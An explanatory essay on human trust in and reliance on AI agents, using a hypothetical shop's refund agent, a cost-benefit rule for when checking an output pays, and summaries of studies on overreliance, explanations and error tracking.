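Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. An "agent" is any person or machine that acts for someone else. Reliance is behaviour, such as sending the agent's reply without checking it. Trustworthiness is the system's actual ability to do what the person needs.

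Trust is only one influence on reliance, and Lee and See list workload and self-confidence among the others. A clerk with 14 seconds for each case may approve the proposals of an agent they distrust because they have no time to check them. Another clerk may trust the agent completely and still open every case because the shop's rules require it. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that clerks trust the agent, and you can't tell from a survey of their trust how often they check its proposals.

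Trusting people aren't necessarily careless. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment with a machine whose reliability stayed constant, in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust.

People can base their trust in a system on what it has done so far (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). The operator of the oil cooler has all three kinds of information. The shop knows what the refund agent is for and can count its mistakes, but nobody can read the agent's rules from its weights. Trust in the agent therefore has to rest mainly on performance. According to Lee and See, trust with only one basis can be fragile. One embarrassing reply may damage the agent's reputation more than its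 record justifies.

### Use, misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who work with the machine, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

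Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. False alarms often occur because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the shop's requests is fraudulent, and a fraud alarm catches 90% of those but also goes off for 1% of honest requests. On a day with 2,000 requests, it will flag about two fraudulent requests and 20 honest ones. About eleven in twelve alarms will be false, so a clerk may soon stop looking at them.

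Lee and See describe several ways trust can match or fail to match a system's capability. They call the match in overall level "calibration", a word researchers also use for a model's stated confidence.

| | Good match | Bad match at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Trust is as high as capability | The manager expects one mistake a week from an agent that makes six a day |
| Resolution | Large differences in capability produce large differences in trust | The manager trusts an agent that is right 99% of the time hardly more than one that is right 80% of the time |
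| Functional specificity | Trust differs between functions | A programmer trusts the agent's tax advice because it writes good code |
| Temporal specificity | Trust changes when capability changes | Clerks trust a new version exactly as much as the old one |

### What an agent's reliability refers to

Two agents can both be 80% reliable but fail in different ways. Suppose agent A always fails on two of ten equally common kinds of request, while agent B fails at random on a fifth of every kind. A clerk who trusts agent A 80% on every request will trust it too much on the two kinds it fails, such as gift cards, and too little on the other eight. For agent B, 80% is the right level of trust for every request, at least until the clerk sees the output.

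A clerk should also react differently to a mistake by each agent. If agent B gets a gift card wrong, its chance of success on the next one is still 80%, so a clerk who trusts it less after each failure and more after each success is only reacting to chance. If agent A fails on one gift card, it will fail on all of them.

Suppose the clerk thinks the agent is equally likely to be A or B. Before any tests, the chance of failure is 20% on every kind of request. The agent then fails on a gift card. Both types had a 20% chance of doing so, so they remain equally likely. Agent A would certainly fail on the next gift card and agent B would have a 20% chance of failing, so the clerk should now expect a 60% chance of failure. For any other kind of request, the chance of failure falls to about 16%, because agent A has only one bad kind left among the other nine. A single mistake should therefore greatly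 lower trust in the agent's handling of gift cards and slightly raise trust in the rest of its work.

A single accuracy figure can also hide the failures that matter most. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that finds plasma cells in bone marrow samples. One criterion for diagnosing multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, is that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow. Suppose a sample of 1,000 cells contains 120 abnormal plasma cells, and the software misses 30 of them but classifies every other cell correctly. It is 97% accurate, but it reports 9% instead of 12%, which puts the patient below the threshold.

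Researchers call the abilities of language models "jagged" because success on a hard task doesn't guarantee success on an easier one. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), noted in February that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in long tasks. Models have improved since, so these examples may be out of date. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable.

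### When a check is worth its cost

A person who doesn't know whether an output is right can still work out whether to check it. If e is the chance that the output is wrong, L the loss if the error gets through, c the chance that the check catches it and k the cost of the check, then checking pays when

e × L × c > k

Two examples with invented figures apply the rule to a low-stakes and a high-stakes output. In both, a clerk's time costs $30 an hour and a programmer's costs $60.

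| | Refund for a $180 coat | Change to the code that calculates tax |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (e) | 0.3% | 2% |
| Loss if it gets through (L) | $180 | $20,000 |
| Chance that the check catches it (c) | 60% | 40% |
| Expected saving (e × L × c) | $0.32 | $160 |
| Cost of the check (k) | $1 for two minutes | $60 for an hour |
| Decision | Skip the check | Check |

If all 2,000 daily requests were like the coat, checking every one would cost $2,000 a day and save about $650. The clerk is sensible to skip these checks, even though about six mistakes a day will get through. Checking the refund would save money only if the error rate were above about 0.9%.

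The rule compares one check with no check. To choose between two checks, the shop should subtract each one's cost from its expected saving and pick the one with the larger result. A one-minute glance at the tax code might cost $1 and catch 10% of errors, for a net saving of $39. That is better than no check, but the hour's review has a net saving of $100.

Skipping a check is a mistake when one of the figures is wrong for the case at hand. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) attributes some misuse and disuse to people misjudging the value of the automated or the manual option. If the agent gets 20% of gift-card refunds wrong, checking a $50 refund has an expected saving of $6, so a clerk who skips the check because the agent is "99.7% accurate" is using the wrong error rate. People can also overrate their own checks. The programmers in *Looks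 Fine to Me* missed defects and still felt confident.

The loss from a mistake may also fall on someone other than the person checking. A clerk with a target for the number of cases spends time on each check, while the customer or the shop bears the loss if a mistake gets through. Skipping the check is then rational for the clerk even though it harms others, and telling the clerk to be more careful won't change that incentive.

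The rule is not enough in two other cases. If an error comes from an outdated policy document, finding it once prevents many later errors, so L should include the losses from those errors too. If a mistake could bankrupt the shop, an average loss is a poor guide, and the shop should limit what the agent can do instead of relying on someone to check its work.

People do seem to weigh these costs and benefits. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with five studies in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. When the researchers paid more for correct answers, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

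Studies usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Someone who correctly decides that $180 refunds aren't worth checking will accept all of the wrong ones, so a high share shows bad judgement only if checking would have been worth the effort.

### What people infer from a few answers

To apply the rule, a person needs to estimate the error rate for the task at hand. New users usually have only a few examples from other tasks to go on. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and moral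 reasoning.

For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates, so the researchers chose later pairs that were more likely to prompt a revision. They then trained a small language model to predict these revisions. They used its predictions in place of real users to test how well eight models matched people's expectations.

The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and can give extra weight to the wrong ones. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for a user who would rely on any answer with a better than 50% chance of being right, but the worst, 0.379, for a user who required 99%. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392 at 99%. The differences at that threshold are small, and all eight models are now obsolete, so the ranking no longer matters much.

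The reasoning behind the result doesn't depend on those models. Vafa and colleagues compare a model that can only do arithmetic with one that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user may correctly learn to use the weaker model only for arithmetic, and it will always be right. The same user sees the stronger model solve advanced problems and gives it all three kinds of question. If these are equally common, it will be right two thirds of the time. The user therefore gets more wrong answers from the stronger model, even though it is at least as good on every question.

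Later work supports the idea that people judge models as though they were human. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites research in which people could predict a person's performance on one task from their performance on another, but did poorly when predicting a language model's performance this way. It also cites evidence that people assume a model will struggle with the same questions a person would. In its own laboratory experiment, people also projected themselves onto the model.

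A more recent experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), used money to measure reliance. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex.

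Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best strategy is to bid what the chance is worth to you. Someone who cares only about average winnings and expects to succeed 60% of the time should bid $0.30. The last column of this table shows each average bid divided by $0.50.

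| Errors in ten attempts | Success rate shown | Average bid | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

More errors lowered the bids, as expected. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have disliked the risk, so the low bids don't show that they trusted it too little. But the success rate they saw fell by 40 percentage points, while the chance of success implied by their bids fell by only 12, to 42%. It would have fallen to 30% if doubts about their own instructions had reduced every chance in the same proportion. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor resolution.

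The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to reduce reliance more than errors on complex ones. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference small enough to be chance. In a questionnaire, however, errors on simple diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI slightly more. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with strengths and weaknesses unlike a person's if they can learn its pattern, as they do with calculators. In this experiment the pattern was fairly easy to learn, because the errors depended on how complex the diagrams were.

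### How sure an answer sounds

Users also judge a model by the answer itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared users' confidence in answers with the models' confidence, calculated from token probabilities. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

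Users were generally too confident in the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, and they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence separated the two fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Users' confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The models' explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

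Another 179 people saw explanations of different lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. The opening phrases also strongly affected their confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Because this analysis selected cases from existing data, it is weaker evidence than a new experiment would have been.

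Even then, users didn't choose more correct answers themselves. Most lacked the knowledge to improve on the models. In the multiple-choice experiments, when users changed a model's answer, their answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can look up the right answer or pass the question to somebody who knows. The three models are old, and newer ones may express doubt differently, but a shop could repeat the test with its own agent and clerks.

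### Explanations and the cost of checking

Explanations might help people catch an AI's mistakes by letting them look for flaws in its reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people, who either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The study used questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

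On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When highlighted words were added to explain the answer, their accuracy was 88%, not a significant change. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted more of its answers in both cases. Even explanations written by people didn't significantly improve overall accuracy.

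The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation of its answer did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to recognise, and the researchers suggest that participants noticed them and learned to rely on the AI less.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because people have little reason to check them. In many studies, checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. In their maze experiments, explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes. On harder ones, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people without them. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance further.

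This fits the checking rule. If the refund agent writes three paragraphs about why a customer deserves a refund, the clerk still needs two minutes to check the case, at a cost of $1. If the agent instead shows the delivery date beside the relevant line of the policy, both taken from the shop's records, the clerk may need only ten seconds, at a cost of about $0.08. The expected saving from a check is $0.32 either way, so the check is worth making only in the second case.

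Replacing the clerk with a second language model doesn't automatically make explanations more useful. When Liu and Gao gave a model true notes about the code it was reviewing, its accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A different approach makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements. Some people immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

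The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions on questions they would have answered better alone. They also liked and trusted the most effective designs least. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more on average, so the reviewers who most need help may benefit least. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that forcing functions reduced reliance on correct suggestions too.

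A forced decision gets the shop a more careful check in exchange for staff time, so the same rule applies. A 30-second wait on each of 2,000 daily requests would take almost 17 hours of clerks' time. Asking a programmer to write down what a change to the tax code should do before reading the agent's version might take five minutes, or $5, and would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of catching an error by more than about one percentage point.

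### Can anyone track a changing system?

Some would object that matching trust to capability is the wrong aim for language models. A supplier can replace the model overnight, its ability varies from task to task, and people learn of only some of its mistakes. The bidding experiment suggests that people respond weakly even to a success rate they have just seen. By the time a clerk has learned what the agent can do, the agent may have changed. *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023), a later review, has "responsivity and resilience" in its subtitle, where the 2004 paper had "appropriate reliance".

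The objection is persuasive about a person's unaided impressions, but clerks don't have to rely on those. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people such as developers study combined records over days or weeks. The shop can keep a record for each kind of request and use it to decide what clerks check. The figures here are invented, and a check still takes two minutes.

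| Kind of request | Checked this month | Wrong | Error rate at which checking pays | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return, $180 | 400 | 1 (0.25%) | 0.9% | Spot checks only |
| Gift card, $50 | 60 | 12 (20%) | 3.3% | Check every one |
| Partly returned set, $300 | 60 | 9 (15%) | 0.6% | Check every one |

The clerk no longer has to judge by feel how good the agent is at gift cards. The record is also more specific than most people's trust, and the shop can start a new one whenever the supplier changes the model. But the record is imprecise. With one mistake in 400 ordinary returns, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, so the decision about them is provisional.

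Spot checks can be worthwhile even where checking every output isn't, because they reveal changes in the error rate. Suppose an update raises the rate from 0.3% to 5%. A clerk who checks 100 random cases a week, about 14 a day, has roughly an even chance of finding a mistake on the first day and will almost certainly find one within the week. If each mistake costs $180, the update would cost the shop about $17,000 a day in extra mistakes. A year of these checks costs $5,200, so revealing one such update eight hours sooner would pay for them.

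Small changes in the error rate are much harder to notice. If the rate only doubled to 0.6%, three months of spot checks would find about eight mistakes instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. Missing such a change matters less, because checking every ordinary return still wouldn't be worthwhile at 0.6%.

Clerks also have to act on the record. Gitau recommends interfaces that make it easy to disagree with the AI, explicit confirmation before its recommendations enter a patient's file, and audits that feed error patterns back to developers. People can end up confirming without checking, but an easy way to disagree would give the shop more reports of mistakes for its records.

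Records can't help with work the shop rarely repeats. The manager doesn't have 400 similar cases to compare with an agent's advice on which coats to stock next winter. The manager can order fewer coats at first, so that less money depends on whether the agent is right.
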